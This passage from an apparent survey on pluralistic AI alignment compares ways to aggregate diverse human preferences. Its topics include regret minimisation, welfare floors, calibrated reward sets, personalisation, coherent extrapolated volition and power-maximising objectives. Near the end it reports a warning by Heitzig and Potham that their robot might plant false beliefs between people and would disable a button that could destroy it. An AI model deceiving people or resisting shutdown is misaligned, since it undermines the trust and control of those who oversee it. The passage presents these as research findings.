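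Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it would get from its own ideal policy minus the reward it gets from the shared one, so adding a constant to all its rewards doesn't change its regret. In the household, Q and R tie because the largest regret is 4 under both, for Ana under Q and for Chloe under R, while under S it is 5. The scale of the rewards still matters, since doubling Chloe's rewards would double her regrets. Their method trains one language model for each type of annotator, then trains a shared model, giving more influence to the types with the largest regrets.

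Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe work on a whole family of welfare functions called $p$-means:

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

If $p$ is 1, this is average utility. As $p$ approaches 0, it ranks options by the product of people's utilities, and as $p$ becomes very negative, it approaches the lowest individual utility. Optimising these functions takes a lot of computation because a developer normally has to retrain the model whenever $p$ changes. Projection optimization replaces the problem with a series of weighted sums. A version that needs almost no training combines policies already trained for the separate objectives.

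They also describe portfolios, small sets of policies that include a nearly optimal one for each welfare function in a wide range. For the household, a portfolio of Q, R and S would cover the sum, the product and the minimum. The owners could then compare three routines instead of arguing about the value of $p$.

### Impact space

Wojtowicz and colleagues provide a common framework for many of these objectives. They consider a system that repeatedly chooses between two options, again with utilities that are weighted sums of features. For question $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the features of one option minus those of the other, and $p_z$ the probability that the system chooses the option listed first. The system's impact is

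$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(p_z - \tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big],$$

which measures how much more of each feature the system provides than it would by tossing a coin on every question. If $\theta_n$ is the vector of person $n$'s weights, that person's gain over coin tossing is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$. The impact therefore summarises the system's effect on everyone, and each person's welfare is linear in it.

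Suppose the robot has to choose between a scrubbing machine and a mop to clean the kitchen as often as it has to choose between a vacuum and a broom to clean the hall. The machine provides 8 more units of cleaning than the mop but 4 fewer units of quiet. The vacuum provides 4 more units of cleaning than the broom but 8 fewer units of quiet. Ana gets 1 point of utility from each unit of cleaning and Chloe gets 1 from each unit of quiet, so the two numbers in the impact are also Ana's and Chloe's gains.

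| Kitchen | Hall | Ana's gain | Chloe's gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Vacuum | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Machine | Broom | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mop | Vacuum | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Mop | Broom | −3 | 3 | 0 |

On a graph, these four impacts are the corners of a parallelogram. By randomising, the robot can reach every point in the parallelogram but none outside it. More questions can add corners, but the feasible set is always a convex polytope centred on the point that represents coin tossing. Maximising a weighted sum of utilities over such a set is a linear program.

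Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that every impact strictly inside the polytope corresponds to exactly one setting of the model's parameters, ignoring parameter changes that affect none of the questions. A designer can therefore choose the impact first and then work out the model. The model can approach impacts on the edge but not reach them, because they require complete certainty on some questions, which this kind of model approaches only as its parameters grow without limit.

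### Voting on each question

The machine and the broom give the highest total, but here too a person can gain by exaggerating. If Ana claims that each unit of cleaning is worth 3 points, the robot will also use the vacuum, which raises her true gain from 1 to 3 and lowers Chloe's from 1 to −3.

Voting by issues prevents this by ignoring how strongly people feel. For each question, the designer fixes a rule that turns votes into a probability. An extra vote for an option must never make the system less likely to choose it, and the system must follow a unanimous vote. Under these conditions the procedure is strategyproof, meaning that people can't do better than vote for what they want, because a person's welfare is a sum over the questions and their vote on one question affects only that question's term. Gibbard's theorems permit fewer strategyproof procedures because they allow any preferences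 over outcomes.

Random dictatorship is a special case in which each option's probability equals the combined weight of the people who voted for it. A developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, since one model can reproduce the same average impact, exactly or as closely as desired. Ana and Chloe disagree on both questions, so with equal weights random dictatorship amounts to a coin toss each time and achieves a total gain of 0, although 2 was possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for any weights there are preferences for which random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best total. This can happen when a small group has a strong preference and an overwhelming majority weakly prefers the opposite.

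A different voting rule would solve this case. The robot could use the machine unless both owners object, and the vacuum only if both agree. This rule is strategyproof and selects the machine and the broom. But the designer has to choose the rule before seeing anyone's votes, and so would already need to know which job bothers Chloe more.

### How pooled RLHF fits with the Borda theorem

Pooled RLHF can have the same overall effect as copying a randomly drawn annotator on each question. This result and the Borda theorem, by which the fitted rewards order options by their average win rates, seem to conflict but follow from the same property of the fit. At the best fit, the average features of the options that the model predicts people will choose match those of the options they actually chose. If every option has its own feature, the model must predict each option's average win rate correctly,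 which is the central step in the proof of the Borda theorem.

The results differ because they are based on different uses of the fitted model. Suppose the robot has to choose between two of the household's original four routines each morning, with every pair equally likely. If it chooses according to the fitted probabilities, it carries out P on 33% of mornings, R on 28%, S on 22% and Q on 17%. Asking a randomly chosen owner each morning would give the same overall percentages, although the fitted probabilities can be wrong for individual pairs. Chloe's expected utility is about 4.4 with either method.

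If the robot can instead follow the highest-reward routine every day, it always carries out P, the Borda winner, and Chloe gets 0. A language model trained to maximize a reward, with only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, behaves more like this, so the comparison with a random annotator is a poor guide to it.

The framework also shows that a developer who knows which annotator gave each answer can reweight the answers question by question so that ordinary RLHF fits any weighted average of the annotators' preferences. A developer who ignores identities and weights everyone's answers equally loses this option, and the fit then depends only on the share of votes each option received.

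### Welfare floors

Maximising total utility can leave someone worse off than coin tossing would. Suppose each unit of cleaning really is worth 3 points to Ana. The machine and the vacuum now give her 9 points and Chloe −3, a total of 6, while the machine and the broom give a total of 4. The designer can prevent Chloe's loss by requiring that her gain be at least 0. The best policy is then to use the machine every time and the vacuum a quarter of the time. Ana gains 4.5 and Chloe 0, so the requirement reduces the total from 6 to 4.5.

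Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that floors work by adding weight. Under a set of floors, the best policy also maximises

$$\sum_n (w_n + \eta_n)\,\theta_n\cdot\psi,$$

where the extra weight $\eta_n$ is zero for everyone whose welfare is above their floor. In the example, Ana and Chloe each start with a weight of 1, and Chloe's extra weight is 0.5. The vacuum's benefit to Ana, 12, then equals its weighted cost to Chloe, 1.5 × 8. The robot has no reason to favour either the vacuum or the broom, and the floor determines how often it uses each. The extra weight is also the price of protection, since raising Chloe's floor by 1 point lowers the total by half a point.

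A designer could set a floor that guarantees each person what they would get from a random dictatorship, or one that limits their loss to a fixed share of their largest possible gain. The highest floor that everyone can reach gives the same result as maximising the minimum. In the example, that floor is about 1.3 points each, and the total falls to about 2.6, less than half of the highest possible total. A designer can also let one person lose if the average gain is large enough, or limit how much serving one person may reduce everybody else's utility.

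A floor of zero is always achievable, because tossing a coin on every question gives everyone zero. But how much it protects people depends on the options. If most questions offer one decent answer and one terrible one, choosing at random is bad for everyone, so a guarantee of doing no worse protects them little. Floors also let people gain by lying. If Chloe falsely claims to dislike each unit of cleaning as much as she likes each unit of quiet, her floor will stop the robot from using the vacuum at all, and her real gain will rise from 0 to 1.

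### Tests on human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the framework to four sets of real choices. In one, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In another, 19 people involved with a food charity chose between possible recipients of donated food. The third set came from the Moral Machine, a large online survey in which people choose which of two groups to save in trolley problems. In the fourth, 2,387 annotators chose between AI responses. The researchers estimated each person's weights from that person's own choices.

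The table shows how much of the highest possible total welfare is lost under a random dictatorship with equal weights. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people favouring each option. The last column shows how often the estimated weights predicted choices that the researchers had held back.

| Choices | Majority margin | Welfare lost | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
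| Kidney allocation | 66 points | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| AI responses | 60 points | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donation | 52 points | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The losses are smaller when people agree more, and none approaches the worst case. The researchers describe the losses as limited, but 42% is a large loss to accept in exchange for honest reports. The trolley figure is also the least reliable. The estimated weights had a log loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate or overconfident probabilities, of 1.01 on the trolley problems. Giving every choice a probability of 50% would have scored 0.69, a lower and therefore better score.

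For the AI responses, all three rules without floors (maximising total welfare, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship) left some annotators worse off than random answers would have. When the researchers modelled people as choosing very consistently, welfare varied least from person to person under random dictatorship in all four datasets.

Floors removed the harm but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this loss came from protecting a few annotators whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. When the researchers removed one of these people from the data, that person's floor disappeared and everyone else did better.

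### Linear utilities and who sets the floors

These results depend on utilities being linear in the chosen features, but a designer can capture nonlinear effects by adding squares or products of the original features and applying the same method. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by adding squared terms. Predictions clearly improved only for kidney allocation, where accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.1%. On the food and trolley data, the more complex model made worse predictions, probably because each person had answered too few questions. On the AI responses, it was more accurate but had a worse log loss. If people's utilities did include the squared terms, a system that ignored them would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of total welfare.

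Adding features doesn't remove the assumption that welfare is a sum over separate questions. Chloe might tolerate the machine or the vacuum but not both on the same day. Her best vote on the kitchen would then depend on what the robot does in the hall, and voting by issues would no longer be strategyproof. People may also want a system to treat similar cases alike, which depends on all the answers together.

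A Bradley–Terry fit tends to give longer weight vectors to people who answer more consistently, so a sum of utilities counts those people more. Ge and colleagues avoid this by giving everyone's vector the same length. Either choice is an interpersonal comparison, and it affects who needs a floor and how much the floor lowers total utility.

The guarantees also require the designer to know roughly which questions the system will face, and they hold exactly only if training leaves the features unchanged. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much accuracy is lost when training changes the features too.

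They acknowledge that the weights and floors give power to whoever sets them, but argue that pooled RLHF already distributes influence and harm through the choice of annotators, and that explicit numbers are easier to challenge. They leave open who should set those numbers. That question is harder because floors protect people regardless of why they object. An annotator who enjoys insulting answers gets a floor like everyone else, and if most people want polite answers, meeting that floor will make the system ruder to all of them.

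## Keeping several reward functions instead of one

Giving each user a separate reward function removes a conflict when the decision can differ from user to user, but not when a single decision binds everyone. The annotator who enjoys insulting answers makes the system ruder to everybody only because everybody gets the same system. A chatbot with a separate reward function for each user could insult that person and stay polite to the rest. Separate reward functions wouldn't settle when the household robot should trim the hedge, because Chloe hears the trimmer no matter who asked for it.

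*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) illustrates the second kind of decision. Its method learns a personalised reward model for each annotator and treats these models as potential members of a jury, so it still needs a rule for combining their evaluations into a verdict.

### Pairwise calibration

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a small set of reward functions that disagree with each other as often as people do. Suppose the set contains functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to one. The share of the set that prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$ is

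$$\hat p(y,z) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(y) > r_j(z)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If $p(y,z)$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$, the set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(y,z) - p(y,z))^2\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The average is over prompts and pairs of answers from the starting model. The developer needs to know how the annotators split on each pair, but not who they were.

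In the household, Ben ranks the original four routines P, R, S, Q and Chloe ranks them Q, R, S, P. A set that weights Ben's ranking two-thirds and Chloe's one-third matches the owners' split on five of the six pairs. It is wrong only about R and S, because both rankings put R above S while Ana prefers S. The average squared error is $(1/3)^2/6$, or about 0.019. A single function has to rank one routine above the other in every pair, so its error is at least 0.111. Adding Ana's ranking and weighting all three equally would reduce the error to zero.

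Halpern and colleagues prove that $\lceil 1/(4\varepsilon)\rceil$ reward functions are enough to keep the average squared error at or below $\varepsilon$, however many annotators or possible answers there are. Suppose we draw $k$ annotators at random and give their reward functions equal weight. If a share $p$ of all annotators prefer $y$ to $z$, the share in the sample has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Since this bound holds on average across random sets, at least one set must have an average squared error of at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five functions are therefore enough for a typical error of 10 percentage points, and 100 are enough for 5 points.

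This proof doesn't help a developer find the set, because nobody observes the annotators' complete reward functions. Even for one prompt, and even if the developer knows exactly how annotators split on every pair, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set unless P = NP. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one function at a time. Each new reward model learns from the existing mixture's errors, and the method then readjusts all the weights.

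They tested this on four datasets. For each, they trained eight reward models from Llama-3-8B, a small open language model. On all four, a mixture of two to four models matched the splits on new prompts better than any single function that takes one side on every pair could. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

That comparison is too favourable to the mixture, since a Bradley–Terry model also predicts percentages. The single model fitted to the household's comparisons has an average squared error of about 0.004, lower than the two-function set's 0.019. But a robot trained hard to maximise that model's reward will always choose P, whereas training a separate policy on each function in the set preserves the disagreement. The experiments didn't train such policies. Instead, the researchers used the reward models to rank 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings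 differed.

### What the set can misrepresent

The functions need not correspond to real people, because different rankings can produce identical splits, as an earlier example showed. A set containing the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A is perfectly calibrated to two people who rank the answers B, A, C and C, A, B. Half of its functions put A first, although A is neither person's favourite. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't tell from comparisons of two answers how often each answer would come first among several. Developers would have to ask people to rank the answers or to pick the best of more than two.

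A calibrated set might also include a function that represents extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the functions that conflict most with the population's judgements while limiting the damage to calibration. The guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. In one of their datasets, the average majority was 63%, so every reward function must conflict with at least 37% of judgements. The theorem then can't rule out that outliers make up more than half of the set's weight.

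### Sampling, showing several answers, or matching

Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use the set. In one, the system draws a function at random, in proportion to the weights, and follows its policy. Unlike a maximal lottery, this gives a 49% minority its preferred answer about half the time. The researchers recommend it for creative work, where variety is valuable. For a decision that binds everyone, it amounts to a random dictatorship, which in the household never selects the compromises R and S.

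A second approach is to show answers from several policies side by side, or to combine them into one statement. Side-by-side answers suit advice, because each reader can decide which to follow. They don't suit a robot whose actions affect both Chloe and Ben, because it can't satisfy them both if one picks a quiet morning and the other a loud one.

The third approach matches each user with the policy closest to their stated preferences, which resolves the conflict over insulting answers. On highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than any of the three approaches.

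### Clusters and personal reward models

If the data record who made each comparison, the developer can group similar annotators, as MaxMin-RLHF does, but give each group its own policy instead of a shared one. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) presents clustering as a compromise between one model for everybody, which serves people badly, and one per person, which is impractical. Many methods estimate each person's preferences and then cluster the estimates, which works poorly when each person has given little feedback. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead pools similar users' data from the start by learning the groups and their reward models together, and finds that this gives more stable groups.

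Halpern and colleagues object that clustering assumes people's preferences carry over from one context to another. Someone may agree with one group about humour and with another about medical advice. *MiCRo* (2025) partly addresses this by combining several Bradley–Terry models with weights that depend on the prompt.

Personal reward models go further by giving each user $u$ their own weights on a few shared functions:

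$$r_u(y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(y).$$

The system learns the shared functions $\phi_k$ from everyone's data, so for a new user it has to learn only the weights. For example, one function might reward brevity and the other thoroughness. A short answer scores 2 for brevity and 0 for thoroughness, and a long answer scores 0 and 1. If a user chooses the short answer, and the choice was not a mistake, their weight on brevity could be anything between one-third and one.

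*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) notes that users in PRISM, a dataset often used for this research, have only 5.7 conversations on average. The paper's method therefore estimates a probability distribution for each user's preferences instead of a single point, and gives uncertain estimates less influence in training. On three benchmarks, it predicted choices more accurately than four earlier personalised methods, including for users who were not in the training data.

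*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, and its results were less impressive. It contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which one answer meets a particular user's criteria and the other violates them. The table shows how often reward models picked the one that met the criteria.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, without the user's profile | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
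| Bradley–Terry | 59.3% | 57.5% | 60.9% |
| GPO (personalised) | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.6% |
| VPL (personalised) | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| SynthesizeMe (personalised) | 60.0% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| PAL (personalised) | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

A general model that had no information about the user did best, partly because the wrong answers were also somewhat worse in general. People rated their helpfulness at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against about 4.9 for the right ones. Gemini-3-Flash had also written the answers. The personalised methods were at a disadvantage because they used a much smaller model and couldn't learn from a series of choices, as the dataset has only one question per user.

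Comparisons may not be the best source of information about a person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a method that relies on a user's profile instead of comparisons from that user. The method matched VPL on three datasets, and GPO, which needs comparisons, was only slightly better.

### Competition among providers

The approaches so far assume a well-meaning developer who is trying to serve everyone. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026, first released in 2025), Collina, Goel and colleagues ask whether users can do well when every provider has its own agenda. They assume that some weighted sum of the providers' utilities, plus a constant, is close to the user's utility. For example, two drug companies might each offer a doctor an AI system that values patients' health but gets an extra point of utility when the doctor prescribes that company's drug. If every prescription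 is for one of the two drugs, the biases cancel out, because the average of the two systems' utilities is always the patients' health plus half a point.

In one version of the model, each provider commits to a way of answering questions, and the doctor tries them all and picks the most useful. If the doctor ended up with bad advice, better advice would raise the doctor's utility, and therefore the weighted sum of the providers' utilities, so at least one provider would gain from it. That provider could offer the better advice, and the doctor would choose it. So bad advice can't persist in a Nash equilibrium, and the doctor does about as well as with a perfectly aligned system.

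Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend this to many users with different goals. They assume that each provider's utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action, and that each user's utility is close to a weighted sum of the providers' parts for that user. If providers can treat each user differently, the earlier argument applies to each user separately, so in every equilibrium each user does nearly as well as with an aligned provider that knows only what all the providers know.

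The guarantee can fail if each provider must offer the same model to everyone. Suppose two providers know which of 20 answers is correct. Each of two users gets 1 for giving the correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for not answering. The first provider gets 1/3 if the first user is correct and 2/3 if the second user doesn't answer. The second provider's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. If a provider's model reveals the answer, both users learn it, and that provider gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. Neither provider therefore reveals the answer, and the users get 0.1 each. If providers could offer each user a different model, the first provider would tell the first user the answer and the second provider would tell the second user, so each user would get 1.

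A single public model for everyone can still work if providers can reveal everything they know, and under the stronger assumption that each provider's utility is a weighted sum of the users' utilities. But one new user with different goals can then spoil the outcome for the others. With personalisation, existing users keep their guarantee.

The researchers checked the assumptions against opinion polls, treating demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Combinations of models matched each group's answers better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the match. Errors were 30–40% larger under the stronger assumption. This shows that the assumptions are roughly plausible on average, but the theorems require them to hold in every case, and the models in the test weren't competing for users.

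*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion. In its setup, each platform chooses one AI model from a fixed list and offers it to all its users. In one example, the first model scores 0.90 for half the users and 0.35 for the other half, and the second scores 0.85 and 0.80 for the same halves. Two competing platforms each adopt a different model, users pick the one that scores higher for them, and average welfare is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms switch to it, and average welfare falls to 0.84. The two results are compatible because these platforms can't personalise or design a better model to win users back.

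In both models, one user's actions don't affect other users, so the results don't apply to decisions like the one about the hedge.

### Whether to limit personalisation

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation as a general goal. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe, and they cite calls to limit it. The poll experiment shows how this could happen. It counted a group as better served by the answers its members already tended to give, so a model that always agreed with them would be ideal by that measure. If users choose providers in the same way, competition will reward agreement, and a provider that limits personalisation may lose customers.

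One proposal is to keep the set of reward functions small. Halpern and colleagues (2025) argue that a handful of functions can preserve real disagreement without tailoring answers to each individual. A small set limits how finely a system can divide people, but each function can still be one-sided. A user matched to one of five functions still sees answers from only that one. Showing users answers from several functions addresses one-sidedness more directly, at least for those who read more than the first answer.

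## Replacing present preferences with idealised values, power or agreed norms

Each reward function describes what somebody wants now, no matter how many a developer keeps. Those preferences may be based on mistakes, change soon or include a wish to hurt someone. Some designers therefore want an AI to combine something else, such as the preferences people would have after more thought, their power to pursue whatever goals they may have, or the norms they could agree on.

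### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates idealised values with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this to all of humanity, and Yudkowsky intended it for an AI far more capable than people. The AI would predict what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish to be, and had developed further in the company of others. It would then act on the wishes that agree. Three quantities describe the predictions:

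- Spread is unpredictability. If Ben's future wishes depend on whether he takes up gardening, and nobody can predict that, his volition has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Ana's volition is muddled if she would complain about the noise when the robot scrubs the floors and about the dirt when it doesn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are today. Fred would accept box B at once, but at a long distance people would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

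Coherence is high when many people's extrapolated wishes agree, those wishes are strong and clear, and few people strongly object. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. He gives no formula. If coherence were the number of people multiplied by the strength of their wishes, the 10% would have to care six times as much as the 60% to counter them. The AI would then have to compare the strength of different people's wishes, as it would for a weighted sum.

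The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, instead of guessing. Yudkowsky also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it.

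CEV is only a starting point, because the AI would also work out what procedure people would want it to follow, and might replace CEV with that. This made Yudkowsky doubt his rules about coherence before he finished the paper, because if every change to the procedure requires a compromise, people can hardly ever remove that requirement. He decided that the rules might not belong in the initial design, which leaves it less clear how that design would handle disagreement.

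Yudkowsky rejected starting with an AI that gives each person their own extrapolated wish, because its programmers would have to set the rules for how different people's wishes interact permanently and on the first attempt. He also objected that an infant's mind may contain no wish to become an adult. He accepted that a collective procedure might let a large majority overrule someone.

### Whether idealised values converge

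Better information should settle some conflicts. If Ana wants the floors scrubbed in the daytime only because she wrongly believes that Chloe can't hear the machine, learning the truth may change her mind. But Chloe's need to sleep in the daytime and Ben's wish for a neat hedge don't rest on mistakes.

Growing up farther together might make people care more about one another. Suppose each owner comes to value a point of utility for either of the others at some fraction of a point of their own. If that fraction is one-half, their favourites still differ, with Ana preferring P, Ben preferring R and Chloe preferring Q. If it is above two-thirds, all three prefer Q. So idealised people could agree about the robot while still favouring themselves, but they would have to be much less selfish than most people are.

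Even completely impartial people can disagree. Someone who wants the largest total will choose Q, and someone who gives priority to the worst off will choose S. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, raises this problem for theories that define moral facts by the preferences of idealised advisors. If those advisors can rank the options differently, the theory needs a rule for aggregating their rankings.

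Nobody can observe extrapolated wishes, so the evidence for convergence is indirect. Yudkowsky points to moral progress, such as the end of racial segregation on American buses, and suspects that later generations will condemn some of what now seems normal. This shows that moral views can change greatly, but not that everyone's would change in the same direction. Yudkowsky himself thought it quite unlikely that there was a single unifying moral theory for people to discover. A commenter on *CEV*, a post about the tension between coherence and extrapolation, argued that people's ideals for themselves differ more than their everyday wants. If so, extrapolating further would reduce agreement, and it might be better to find what people have in common first and extrapolate only that.

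Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that someone could manipulate a society's values to bias an AI that follows them, and names CEV among the designs at risk. Extrapolating from the manipulated values would undo the manipulation's effect only if people who learned about it would then reject the values it had given them.

CEV does less when people's extrapolated wishes diverge. In a later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI acts only to the extent that most extrapolated people would want the same things. That limits the harm it can do, but inaction can also favour some people over others. A household robot that waits for its owners' wishes to agree gives Chloe a quiet day but leaves Ana and Ben with their chores.

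### Writing the definition as a program

June Ku has tried to state such a definition precisely enough to write it as computer code. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of every adult human brain, so nobody could run the program in practice. Its purpose is to turn the philosophical questions into engineering ones. An outline that Ku published in 2019, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, describes the main steps:

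1. For each brain, find the decision algorithm that best explains its activity. The algorithm has to mirror the brain's causal processes, compress them well, and make the person's beliefs and choices as coherent as possible.
2. Simulate all the ways in which the person might continue to develop, and combine the resulting utility functions with a social welfare function. A future self counts for more if it is likely, if it decides well by the person's own standards for what to value, and if its values didn't change through noise, bias or mere association.
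3. Translate each person's combined utility function from the brain's internal concepts into facts about the outside world, so that different people's functions describe the same things.
4. Combine everyone's functions with a social welfare function. Ku compares this to finding their centre of gravity.

Aggregation therefore happens twice, first among one person's possible future selves and then among people. Ku expects idealised human values to overlap a lot but differ in subtle ways, and doesn't rely on them converging.

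A commenter found two problems with the merging step. The first version used rankings of outcomes, which can't settle whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed, and planned to rank lotteries over outcomes instead. These rankings would show how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another, but they still wouldn't put different people's preferences on a common scale.

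The compromise also depends on how the program divides the world into outcomes. Merging two outcomes that everyone regards as the same changes the distances between people's rankings, which may move the centre of gravity. Near-duplicate answers distort Borda scores in a similar way. Ku's first version takes the list of outcomes as given.

Building any theory of ethics into a powerful AI might also be risky, because a small mistake could have huge effects. In *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart*, Ku suggests the AI could check whether the theory in its program matches what people mean by "ought". Ku also thinks relying on the morality of particular people is no safer, since even the most admired people in history had serious moral flaws.

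### Increasing people's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a robot that tries to increase people's power to achieve whatever goals they might have. The robot needs a model of how people would behave if they had each possible goal, but it doesn't have to predict which goals they actually have.

Let $V_h(s,g)$ be the probability that person $h$, starting in situation $s$, would achieve goal $g$. This takes into account people's mistakes and how others are likely to behave. The person's power is

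$$W_h(s) = \log_2 X_h(s), \qquad X_h(s) = \sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}.$$

$X_h$ is roughly the number of goals the person can reliably achieve, and $W_h$ expresses it in bits. A choice between two certain outcomes gives $X_h = 2$, or one bit. Heitzig and Potham set $\zeta$ to 2 so that reliable options count for more. A choice between two coin tosses with four different possible results then gives $X_h = 4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, or zero bits. The robot scores each situation by

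$$U(s) = -\Big(\sum_h X_h(s)^{-\xi}\Big)^{\eta}.$$

Here $\xi$ controls aversion to inequality between people, and an $\eta$ above 1 discourages large changes in power over time. The robot adds up these scores over the future, giving later ones less weight. It chooses actions with better prospects more often, but doesn't always choose the one that seems best, because the formula might omit some important aspect of power.

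In their experiment, Heitzig and Potham set $\xi$ to 1 and $\eta$ to 1.1. Since $\eta$ doesn't affect the ranking of single situations, the robot prefers the situation with the smaller sum of $1/X_h$. Suppose it can arrange the household in two ways, which let the owners reliably achieve the following numbers of goals.

| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total power | Sum of $1/X_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
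| First | 8 | 8 | 1 | 6 bits | 1.25 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 bits | 1.00 |

The robot prefers the second arrangement, although total power is lower. Giving Ana and Ben more goals couldn't make the first arrangement better than the second, because Chloe's term alone is already 1. The trade-offs are milder among people with many options. For example, the robot would take one goal from a person with 100 to give two more to another person with 100, or five more to someone with 200.

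In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar formula from axioms. One axiom requires that adding a person with unlimited power leave the score unchanged. They also prove that, if $k \le 2^{\xi}-1$, no gain to $k$ people with one bit each can make up for reducing another person from one bit to zero.

Setting $\xi$ to 1 protects Chloe's last choice against a gain to one other person, but not against gains to two. If all three owners start with two goals each, the sum is 1.5. Taking one goal from Chloe and giving Ana and Ben three more each lowers the sum to 1.4, so the robot would make that trade. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a $\xi$ of about 33, and the robot would then give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful.

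The objective also affects how the robot deals with individuals. Offering more options eventually reduces people's power, because they make more mistakes when choosing from a long list. The robot may also ask for confirmation before acting. In one of the 2026 examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot asks them to confirm once.

### When one person's power harms another

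Heitzig and Potham say they haven't investigated how people's ability to affect one another's power changes the results. The formula partly accounts for the harm people can do to one another's power, because Chloe's chance of achieving a goal depends on what Ben might do.

Suppose Ben can reliably achieve four goals, and a hedge trimmer would add a fifth. Chloe can achieve two goals, one of which is sleeping through the day. The robot treats Ben's possible goals as equally likely, so it expects that he would wake Chloe with the trimmer on one day in five. Her chance of sleeping would fall to 80%, and her $X$ would fall from 2 to 1.64. The trimmer would therefore lower Ben's $1/X_h$ by 0.05 but raise Chloe's by 0.11. This would increase the sum, so the robot withholds the trimmer.

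If Chloe could achieve ten goals instead of two, the same disturbance would add only 0.004 for her, and Ben would get the trimmer. Her sleep counts as one goal among ten, however much she needs it. The result would be the same if Ben planned to use the trimmer every day, or wanted it only to annoy Chloe, because the robot has no beliefs about his actual goals. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, but they haven't analysed this formally.

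They suggest a compromise in which the robot gives more weight to goals that people probably have. Chloe's sleep could then count for more than goals she is unlikely to pursue. But the robot would again have to infer what people want, and they might again have reasons to mislead it.

Heitzig and Potham also warn that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate, though a penalty for inaccurate beliefs could discourage it. It will usually let people pause it but disable a button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently deprive people of its help.

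### Tests in simulated grids

Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small grid where a locked door separated a human from the place they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know the human's goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The grid contained only one human, so the test doesn't show how well the formula balances people's power.

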